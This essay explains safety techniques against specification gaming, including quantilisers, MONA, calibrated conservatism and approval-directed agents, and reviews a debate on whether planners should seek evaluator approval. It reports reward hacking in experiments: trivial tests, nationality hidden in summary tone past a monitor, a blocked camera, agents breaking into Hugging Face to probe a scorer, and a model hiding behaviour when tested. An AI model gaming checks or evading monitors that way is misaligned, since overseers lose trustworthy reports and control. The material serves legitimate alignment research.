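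Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed the *quantiliser* in 2015. It needs a trusted source of plans and their probabilities, such as the plans that experienced hospital managers would write and how likely they would be to write each one. The quantiliser ranks these plans by score, keeps the top fraction *q*, and draws one of them at random in proportion to its probability in the source. At *q* = 1 it imitates the managers. As *q* shrinks towards zero, its choice approaches the highest-scoring plan that any of them might write.

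MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, gives the main result: on average, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 does at most ten times as much harm as its source, and one with *q* = 0.01 at most 100 times as much. The proof is short. Let *D*(*a*) be the probability that the source produces plan *a*, and *Q*(*a*) the probability that the quantiliser picks it. The top group has a total probability of *q* in the source, and the quantiliser spreads a probability of 1 over it, so no plan becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before:

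*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*

If *h*(*a*) is the harm a plan does, which is never negative, then multiplying both sides by *h*(*a*) and adding up over all plans gives

Σ *Q*(*a*)*h*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *D*(*a*)*h*(*a*).

The left side is the quantiliser's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the source's expected harm. The evaluator's scores do not appear in the bound, so it holds however wrong they are. Suppose one in a million of the managers' plans would cause a disaster. With *q* = 0.01, the chance of a disaster is at most one in 10,000, even if the evaluator ranks every disastrous plan in the top 1%. A search for the highest score might pick a disastrous plan every time.

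A smaller *q* gives better plans but a weaker guarantee. The true values in this table assume normally distributed errors with the same spread as true value, as in the first example of the optimiser's curse.

| Fraction *q* | Average true value of the chosen plan | Limit on expected harm, relative to the source | Highest chance of the one-in-a-million disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | the same | 1 in 1,000,000 |
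| 0.1 | 1.2 | 10 times | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.9 | 100 times | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 2.4 | 1,000 times | 1 in 1,000 |

In the same example, the highest-scoring of 10,000 drafts is worth 2.7, so a board that settles for a plan from the top 1% gives up about 0.8. But if the errors are heavy-tailed, the highest-scoring draft is worth only about 0.04, while a plan from the top 1% is worth about 0.3.

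The quantiliser also prevents the exploit that works against a KL penalty. The policy that produced an absurdly overrated plan one time in 1,000 had to make such plans about 200,000 times as likely as they were under the starting policy. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 can make them at most 100 times as likely.

### Where the guarantee runs out

The bound applies to a single draw. If the hospital used the quantiliser for 1,000 independent plans, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 10 per cent. MIRI notes that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. The risk can grow much faster than in this example when the choices are linked. Suppose a disaster requires the same rare choice three months in a row, and managers have a 1 per cent chance of making that choice each month, independently of the other months. The chance that managers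 cause the disaster is then one in a million. If the system draws the whole three-month programme at once with *q* = 0.01, the chance is at most one in 10,000. If it draws each month's choice separately with the same *q*, each draw can raise the chance of the rare choice from 1 per cent to 100 per cent, which can make the disaster certain.

A more basic problem is that the source of the plans may be unsafe. If one in 100 of the managers' plans leads to disaster, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 gives no guarantee against disaster. A board also could not easily confirm that the true rate is no higher than one in a million, since by the rule of three it would have to observe about three million plans without a disaster.

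The harm in the source also has to be counted separately from any hidden benefit. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019), Carey shows that the guarantee disappears if the score can underrate plans without limit. Suppose 99 plans in 100 save one more life than their scores indicate, and the other loses 99 more lives than its score indicates. On average, the managers' plans are as good as their scores indicate. But if the harmful plans all score in the top hundredth, the quantiliser picks one every time.

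Carey also tested quantilisers on three simple games with deliberately misleading scores, using recordings of people playing. One game scored a simulated hopping robot by how far it leaned forward, although the real aim was to hop along without falling. A system trained to maximise this score leaned forward and fell over. Quantilisers did better than the maximisers in all three games, although the theory did not imply that they would. The strictest quantiliser (*q* = 0.01) was substantially better than plain imitation of the players at hopping, but somewhat worse in the other two games, including pinball, the only game in which the guarantee applied. A shortage of examples may be part of the reason, because the top hundredth of 380 pinball recordings is about four.

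The most serious limitation is that excellent plans can be as rare in the source as disastrous ones. If managers would write a brilliant plan once in a billion attempts, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 proposes it at most once in ten million attempts. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* makes this point about sources that are language models imitating people. A single sample from a model of a good person is about equally unlikely to take over the world and to solve problems in quantum chemistry, and both are very unlikely. Prompting the model to write as an extremely capable person improves its plans, up to the level of the best people. But it also changes the source, so what the board knew about the safety of ordinary managers' plans no longer applies directly.

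A capable source might even propose handing the job to a system without limits. MIRI argues that a quantiliser avoids this if such delegation would be bizarre for the source. Hospital managers in 2015 would probably have found it bizarre, but managers who already ask AI systems for plans are less likely to.

### Rewarding foresight instead of results

A quantiliser restricts which plans the system can choose, but developers can also change what training teaches it to plan for. In *process supervision*, evaluators score the individual steps of a system's work and not just the final result. They could then reject a bad step even if the result looked good. But ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards for all the steps, so a system can still learn to accept a slightly lower score on one step to get a much higher one later.

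Suppose the hospital's planner first chooses which records to keep, and later proposes an admissions policy. The board rates complete records at 8 and thin ones at 6. Complete records show the deaths of transferred patients, and the best policy then earns 5. Thin records omit those deaths, so a policy of transferring the sickest patients earns 10. The total is therefore 13 with complete records and 16 with thin ones. Ordinary training favours thin records, even though the board rated them lower.

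Farquhar and colleagues call such a strategy a *multi-step reward hack*, because neither step would have produced the high total without the other. Their remedy is *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval* (MONA). Each step earns only its own immediate reward plus the overseer's forecast of how useful it will be:

- ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards
- MONA: reward now + the overseer's approval of this step

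When the board's ratings are used as approval, the planner compares 8 with 6 and keeps complete records. It can still learn to prepare for the distant future, but only in ways whose value the board can recognize. This works even if the board does not know about the trick with the transfers.

MONA does not prevent single-step hacks, including attempts to mislead the overseer about the step under review. A whole plan submitted as one document counts as a single step, so MONA gives the planner no reason to leave out a harmful clause that the overseer is likely to miss. The developers therefore have to divide the work into steps that are small enough for the overseer to judge accurately and too small to do unacceptable damage on their own. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this could be a severe restriction for strongly superhuman systems. MONA also cannot guarantee good behaviour, since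 a system might carry out the first half of a hack by accident or pursue goals it acquired in other training.

### Three opportunities to cheat

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards in each. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training had learned to write one trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting lists, it used a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to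 leave room for improvement, which may have affected what it learned.

In the second environment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten summary alone. Nationality predicted the correct decision every time, but the applicant's finances did so only 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision scored +1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA came close to that, while ordinary training exceeded it. The ordinarily trained model had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary, so that the same income and expenses sounded healthy for a Welsh applicant and worrying for an English one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality almost never flagged these summaries. The monitor does not seem to explain the model's subtlety, because the model still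 hid nationality in a run that accidentally rewarded mentioning it.

The third was a small grid on which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but an agent could block the camera with one box and then score with both. Agents trained the ordinary way blocked the camera. Agents trained with MONA pushed in one box, and even an agent that started out blocking the camera learned to stop. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced this difference. However, the approval in the original experiment was unusually good, because the researchers had calculated it from a policy that already behaved as intended. When they added a lot of noise to the approval, agents had to plan several steps ahead to do the task well, and agents that planned too far ahead blocked the camera again.

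MONA can fail if approval for a step depends on what that step leads to. In another version of the loan task, a fixed copy of the model made the decision from each summary, and the result was used as approval for the summary. The model again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone, because doing so swayed the copy. The hospital board could still stop a plan after a bad trial, but using the trial's results as approval for earlier steps would restore the incentive to keep thin records. If approval is based entirely on real results, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

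Excluding results in this way also lowers performance. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, top players thought its 37th move in the second game was a blunder until the game was over. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA could hardly have found that move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. MONA can still surpass its overseer to some extent. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval measures how well an expert would do after each step, the trained system does at least as well as the expert. But they did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, whose failures they thought people could probably still detect and repair.

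### Caution that rises after harm

MONA changes training, while a method published in May 2026 limits a system's choices as it works. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) have the system propose several actions, always including a safe fallback such as doing nothing. A group of weaker overseers scores each action. The penalty Δ for an action is the total amount by which their scores for it differ from their scores for the fallback, and the system takes the action with the highest value of

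usefulness − λ × Δ.

The number λ sets how cautious the system is, and it changes after every decision. If *ℓ* is the harm observed, from 0 to 1, and α the average harm that people are willing to tolerate, then

new λ = old λ + η(*ℓ* − α),

where η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a fully harmful decision raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless decisions thus cancel out one harmful one, which is why the long-run rate settles at no more than one in 20.

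The guarantee follows from the same bookkeeping. Above some level λ̄, the penalty outweighs any advantage and the system always chooses the fallback, which does no harm. So λ can overshoot λ̄ by at most one adjustment, and this limits how much harm can have accumulated. Over *n* decisions starting from λ<sub>0</sub>,

average harm ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ<sub>0</sub>)/η + 1)/*n*.

This holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. But if (λ̄ − λ<sub>0</sub>)/η is 10, for example, the limit is 8.7 per cent after 300 decisions and 60 per cent, or 12 harmful months, after the hospital's 20 monthly admission decisions.

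The guarantee also needs a fallback that never does harm, but patients may die if a hospital does nothing about its admissions. The overseers must score every other action at least slightly differently from the fallback, because no value of λ can block an action with no penalty. Somebody must also observe the harm. Delays and random errors in the reports weaken the guarantee only gradually, but if nobody follows up on the transferred patients, the system counts each decision that led to a death as harmless and becomes less cautious.

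Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a quick, a medium and a thorough repair, and about half the time they instructed it to hide a security flaw in the thorough one. The scores came from ten reviews by a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and the quick repair was the fallback. The last column of this table shows the expected result of choosing at random between the quick and thorough repairs, in the proportion that gives the same rate of flaws.

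| Target rate α | Repairs with a planted flaw | Problems solved | Solved by a random mix with as many flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the quick repair | 0.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the thorough repair | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, as the theory predicts. But it solved at most about one percentage point more problems than the random mix, a difference of a few problems. Most of the safety therefore seems to have come from choosing the fallback more often, and little from the reviewers' ability to spot bad repairs. Holding flaws to 5 per cent also halved the number of problems solved.

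Caution reduced the reward less in a text adventure with moral choices. With a target of 15 per cent, ethical violations fell from 21.5 to 12.7 per cent of choices and the average reward hardly changed (55.5, against 54.0 without limits). A target of 5 per cent lowered the reward to 39.5. Overman and Bayati say that their method is better suited to controlling long-run rates than to preventing extremely rare catastrophes. It adjusts its limits in response to harm that has already happened, so it is of little use to a board whose first mistake could be irreversible.

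### Refusing plans that nobody can follow

A board could do without any of this machinery and refuse every plan it cannot follow. This rule is simple, but it protects the board only from confusion the board notices. Members who missed the clause on page 212 may believe they understand the plan.

This rule gives up good plans such as Move 37 and the use of ether as an anaesthetic, which surgeons adopted in the 1840s, long before anybody could explain how it worked. In Go, people can trust a baffling move that wins, because the rules define winning exactly. Farquhar and colleagues warn that when the score may be wrong, people cannot in general tell whether a baffling plan scores well because it is a discovery or because the evaluator is mistaken.

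Suppose a plan that the board cannot follow would save 10 lives if it is as good as its score suggests and lead to 190 deaths if it is not. Accepting it is worthwhile only if the chance of the bad case is below 5 per cent. By the rule of three, the board would need to see about 60 similar plans carried out without a failure to be confident of that. But a board that refuses all such plans never sees how they turn out, so it cannot learn whether its caution was necessary.

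A less wasteful version would require the board to understand a plan's effects but not the reasoning behind it. Ether would pass after careful trials, and the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would pass because a reliable program has checked the one property that matters. The board could also count a plan as understood if trusted experts can follow it. These changes would let the board accept plans whose effects somebody can test or trace. It would still have to reject plans that work through long chains of consequences nobody can predict, and a much better planner would presumably find many of its advantages in such plans.

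### Whether competition would allow it

A board that thinks limits are wise might still abandon them if a rival searches without them. Rivals compete on the scores others can see, and those scores make limited search look worse than it is. In the example with normal errors, a plan from the top 1% scores about 3.8 on average, while the best of 10,000 drafts scores 5.4. That gap of 1.6 is twice the real difference in value. With heavy-tailed errors, the scores are about 14 and 125, even though the limited search produces the better plan.

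MONA's programming results show the same reversal. The model with ordinary training earned a higher reward but wrote worse programs. A developer who advertised the reward would lose customers by switching to MONA, while one whose customers ran their own tests would gain them. Restraint is therefore not always a competitive disadvantage, but it is when buyers see the proxy score and the harm comes late or falls on somebody else, as in the case of the patients who die in the next city.

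When the harm comes late, a single hospital can stay careful only as long as its funders tolerate its lower figures. A rule that binds every hospital would remove that pressure, but only if inspectors can tell whether a hospital has followed it. If the rule limited the number of drafts, they could check compliance in the system's logs. It would be much harder to check whether a board understood a plan or approved it because another hospital nearby already had.

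## Should a system aim at its evaluator's approval at all?

A planner whose search is limited may still choose plans because they score well, so another remedy is to change that motive. If the hospital's planner wants patients to recover, rather than wanting the board's approval, it has no reason to exploit weaknesses in the board's judgement with a plan that merely looks good. Researchers disagree about whether evaluators could be less careful with such a planner. The debate goes back to a proposal for agents that rely on approval for everything they do.

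### Doing what the overseer would approve of

In 2014 Paul Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents* as an alternative to systems that pursue goals. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes his proposal using an agent called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh rarely has to give an actual rating, so he can oversee many agents at once.

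Arthur acts only on ideas that look good to both him and Hugh, which limits him to the lesser of their abilities. In chess, he would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even if he could find better ones. Christiano suggested ways to raise this limit. Because the rating is hypothetical, Arthur can imagine Hugh having hours to think, powerful computers and many assistants. Hugh could also rate smaller decisions, such as which line of play to examine next, and billions of sensible small decisions might add up to much better chess than Hugh could play himself. Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping* adds that a weak agent could oversee a slightly smarter one by thinking for a long time, and the smarter one could then oversee the next.

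Hugh's ratings also have to reflect how bad each mistake would be. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing if he drives across, and he believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead rates staying put 0.995 whether or not the bridge is safe, Arthur stays, because the expected rating for crossing is still 0.99.

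Christiano expected approval-directed agents to fail gracefully. If the overseer rates carelessly, the agent will just act carelessly, and people will probably notice, whereas a system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from its makers. An approval-directed agent would also accept changes to its design, or even a different overseer, if its current overseer approved.

Christiano saw that Hugh might rate some actions highly because he didn't understand them, and that an agent maximising Hugh's approval might find those actions. He proposed applying approval to Arthur's thinking too. Arthur would perform a calculation only because Hugh would approve of performing it, and Hugh would presumably not approve of a search for his own mistakes. Christiano thought the most important open question was whether anybody could build an intelligent agent this way without introducing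 goal-directed behaviour inside it. The version that most resembles training with a reward model learns from examples what Hugh approves of. Christiano was least comfortable with this version and would not have used it where the stakes were high.

### Turner's case against seeking a high evaluation

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that developers should not try to build systems that want good evaluations. He called this design *grader-optimisation*, meaning planning whose motive is a high evaluation and not the outcome that the evaluation was supposed to measure. His main example is a system for making diamonds. One part, the actor, proposes plans, and another, the grader, estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce. His argument has five steps:

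1. Suppose the developers succeed in making the actor want what they intended, which is plans that the grader rates as highly as possible.
2. The actor then cares about ratings. It will make diamonds only if making them earns the best rating.
3. Any grader that people could build would give some terrible plans extremely high ratings. There are so many possible plans that some of these will outscore every honest one.
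4. A sufficiently capable actor can work out how the grader judges plans, and so find the ones that fool it.
5. As the actor becomes more capable, its plans will therefore have less and less to do with diamonds.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. Turner was about 95 per cent confident that nobody would train a grader that could withstand an actor of equal intelligence, and about 90 per cent confident even if the grader were reasonably smarter. A better grader makes fewer mistakes, but the actor still has reason to look for those that remain. Improving both together doesn't obviously help either, because a smarter actor also understands its grader better. Turner thought the same problem would arise with goals as simple as petting dogs or planting flowers, which he took as a sign that the difficulty comes from the design and not from the complexity of human values.

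This argument doesn't require the actor to tamper with equipment. The grade could be hypothetical, such as the one Albert Einstein would give a plan after thinking about it for a while. The argument also doesn't apply to everyone who compares plans. A man who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not a grader-optimiser. He would be one if his only aim in life were to find the plan he would rate as most fun.

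Turner illustrates the difference with two imaginary children. A mother wants her son to work hard and behave well at school. She could make him care about doing so ("value-child") or about how she would rate his plans for doing so ("evaluation-child"). At first the children behave alike. Then evaluation-child notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously rates plans a little higher if they involve the teacher, so he spends less time working and more time near the teacher. When he becomes far more intelligent, he finds that writing certain symbols on a blackboard and tilting his head would make his model of his mother return a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. Value-child doesn't care about the ratings, so he keeps working.

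Turner thought his argument ruled out approval-directed agents if they had a rich enough choice of actions. Suppose Arthur has ten possible actions at each of 20 steps. Hugh faces ten options at each step if he rates one action at a time, but 10<sup>20</sup> if he rates whole programmes. Turner agreed that a small set of actions should be fairly safe from this problem. But if a single action can be a 300-word message, a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>1,200</sup> possible messages. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but a few might persuade Hugh of almost anything.

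Christiano's idea of having Hugh approve each step of Arthur's thinking is a partial answer, since Arthur would need approval even to search for such a message, but Hugh would have to recognise what the search was for. One reader of Christiano's proposal complained that this only moves the errors from Hugh's ratings of Arthur's actions to his ratings of Arthur's thinking.

### Why value-child might not fool himself

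Value-child also has to judge his own plans, but Turner says the flaws in his judgement do less damage because he isn't trying to get a high rating from himself. In Turner's account, values influence decisions, including decisions about what to think about next. A system that wants diamonds can predict that spending an hour imagining the most persuasive arguments for bad plans would not produce many diamonds, so it spends the hour on better manufacturing methods. It might still choose a bad plan by mistake, but it would be trying to avoid such mistakes, whereas evaluation-child is trying to cause them.

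An agent could plan by generating every possible plan and picking the one with the highest score. Charles Foster, who took part in the discussion, pointed out that such an agent considers what would happen if it carried out each plan, but not what would happen if it planned this way. If it considered that too, it would foresee that the method tends to select plans that fool it, and would choose another method.

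For the same reason, Turner thinks values do not have to be perfect. One student may care slightly more about grades and another about learning, but both will probably do well at school. Someone who stopped salivating at the word "candy" would still like candy. A grader has to be much more accurate when the actor wants high ratings, because one plan with a hugely inflated rating is enough to ruin the outcome.

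A planner's motive could greatly affect its chance of fooling the board. Suppose one possible hospital plan in a million would fool the board completely. If a planner submits 10,000 drafts during training without looking for such plans, the chance that at least one fools the board is about 1 per cent. A planner that wants a high rating, and can tell which plans would fool the board, might find one every time.

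Wei Dai, another participant, doubted that having its own values would give a system this much protection. People have values, yet they fall for scams, join cults and invent destructive ideologies, sometimes while sincerely trying to answer hard questions. An AI system as capable as a society might have to explore as many ideas as that society does, and would encounter more of the dangerous ones. Turner agreed that people sometimes fall for such ideas and said the examples had made him think dangerous thoughts were more common than he had assumed. But he maintained that a system that tries to avoid them is much better off than one that seeks them out.

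Dai also worried that a system that searches less would lose to a competitor that considers every plan. Turner thought the opposite, because the wider search wastes effort on plans designed to deceive and then on defending against them. This is plausible for a search through all possible plans. It is less clear for the hospital, where a rival might compare ten times as many sensible drafts.

### Who checks what the child has learned?

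Rohin Shah's main objection is that Turner's story skips the hard part, which is giving the son exactly the values his mother wanted. She might instead have produced "almost-value-child", who values challenging work, enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Shah argues that any very capable system's plans are strongly selected, and that a small error in what they are selected for can lead to bad outcomes, whether the error is in a grader or in the system's own values.

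Turner suggested taking a model that already understands the world and rewarding it when it collects diamonds. Shah pointed out that the model might put a picture of diamonds in front of its camera, and that the developers might mistake the picture for real diamonds and reward the model. The model could then come to value pictures of diamonds. The people rating the simulated robot hand made the same kind of mistake. The hospital board's error would also be common, because most raters miss the transfer clause. Training would therefore keep rewarding plans that contain the clause, and the planner might come to value a high recorded survival rate instead of patients' lives.

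Turner replied that Shah asked how the values got there without asking the same about the grader and the actor. If developers built a system that cared about diamonds, they would get diamonds, but if they built a grader that cared about diamonds and an actor that wanted high ratings from it, they would not, because the actor would exploit the grader. As Foster put it, a planner that seeks high ratings needs both the intended motive and a grader it can't exploit, while a planner with its own values needs only the motive.

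Shah agreed with the count but not with the conclusion. He thought both requirements come from the same difficulty, that of accurately judging what a model produces. Developers need to do this to avoid rewarding the wrong things and instilling the wrong values, and once they can, they already have a grader that is hard to exploit. He admitted that the argument was loose, since training might need only a fairly good evaluator, while a planner that seeks high ratings would need a nearly perfect one.

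That exception seems important. An evaluator used for training has to be right about the plans the system produces during training, but an evaluator that a planner tries to please has to be right about every plan the planner could find for as long as people use the planner. Two things narrow this difference. First, training is itself a search, because it strengthens whatever scored well. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a policy lost true value in this way, and the result can be explained without assuming that the policy wanted a high score. Second, Shah questioned whether evaluation could stop after training. A system may change as it becomes more capable, just as people who could edit their own brains might damage their values by accident.

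Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, thought Turner was really criticizing simple, fixed graders that face an enormous range of plans. A grader can learn as the plans become more varied, and can mark a plan down if the way it works looks suspicious. It can also tolerate small flaws. If it compares each plan with a billion known patterns, for example, losing a few would hardly matter.

He also argued that giving a system its own values doesn't remove the conflict, because the system can still be in conflict with its programmer. Suppose a programmer wants diamonds and builds a system that values them too, but its definition of a diamond differs slightly from hers. If it finds an easy way to make something that fits only its own definition, she will consider this an exploit, even though it is a clever way to make many diamonds by the system's definition. The system appears free of conflict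 only when the description leaves out the programmer.

Foster answered that such a system does not particularly aim to widen the gap between its values and the programmer's, although it may resist her attempts to correct its values. Evaluation-child, by contrast, gains by finding errors in his mother's ratings. But this difference may not help the programmer much, because a planner that really aims for a high recorded survival rate would still transfer the 40 patients, without trying to deceive anyone.

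### How a system thinks and how it came to think that way

Much of the disagreement came from mixing up two choices. Developers decide how they want a system to think, such as whether it should pursue recovery or the board's rating, and how to train it to think that way. Foster observed that Turner's argument was about the system's thinking, while Shah was asking where that thinking came from. After talking with Byrnes, Turner clarified that he objected to a system whose main or only aim is to increase the grader's output, but not to one that uses a grader while it plans.

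| | Planner that wants a high rating from the board | Planner that wants patients to recover |
|---|---|---|
| What training has to instil | A wish for the rating | A wish for recovery, and not for something that resembles it |
| What the board has to judge correctly | Every plan the planner could find | The plans it produces in training, and later any change in its values |
| What happens if the board misses a harmful clause | The planner looks for more clauses of that kind | Training may teach it to value what the clause achieves |

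Shah and Turner agreed on more than their long exchange suggests. Shah thought that most near-future systems would probably have direct goals even if developers trained them with methods such as debate, and Turner agreed that those methods would produce such systems. Turner's argument gives a good reason not to make approval a capable planner's goal, at least when the planner can choose among a vast number of plans and its evaluators make mistakes it can find. He never argued against using a grader in training, so his argument gives no reason to abandon human feedback or AI critics.

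Shah still saw one advantage in a planner that seeks approval, because people often do not know what they want. Developers who train a system to value diamonds have chosen diamonds over sapphires in advance, whereas an evaluator that is still unsure can give the highest rating to a plan that helps it decide. The board's members may likewise never have weighed discomfort against recovery. Foster suggested that developers could also instil values such as helping people, which leave the details to those being helped. A planner would then consult the board because it wanted to help, although the developers would still have to check that it had learned what helping means.

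Shah and Foster both came to think that the best way to judge a plan might be to understand the planner's reasons for choosing it. If the board could see that the planner chose a plan because it expected patients to recover, the board might trust the plan without foreseeing every consequence. Foster thought developers with that ability should use it to give the planner the right aims from the start, rather than rely on a restraint that the planner's aims gave it no reason to keep. Foster's view seems right where people know what they want, but it depends on reading a system's reasons far more reliably than current lie detectors can.

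### Do models trained on scores come to want them?

Turner's warning would matter less in practice if training a system on scores rarely made it seek them. He argues that reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it, which need not include any thought about reward. Foster gives the example of a simulated robot that learned to backflip from human comparisons. He says the robot learned to do a backflip, not to work out what its raters would like.

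A model can exploit a flawed score without aiming for a high one. Habit is enough to explain the blocked camera and the trivial tests in the MONA experiments, because training had repeatedly rewarded both tricks. Evaluation-child would be more worrying, because in a new situation he would work out what the evaluator rewards and do that, even if nobody had ever rewarded that behaviour.

Some recent systems seem to behave more like this. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were apparently trying to understand the scorer, and one of Anthropic's research agents raised its score by ignoring the weak teacher. In both cases, the systems reasoned about how to score well. But their tasks came with a score, so they may have treated a high score as the assignment. That would not show that they want high scores whenever somebody evaluates them.

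To tell these explanations apart, researchers could train a model on tasks where only good work scores well, then change the scoring rule and tell the model about the change. For example, the new rule might count how often a hospital plan contains the word "survival", while the user still asks for the best plan for patients. A model that pursues its score would fill the plan with the word. Researchers would need further tests to distinguish a model that wants to help patients from one that has merely learned good habits, since neither would do this.

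A negative result would be harder to interpret in a very capable model, because a model that suspected the researchers were really testing its motives could ignore the word in order to get a good evaluation.
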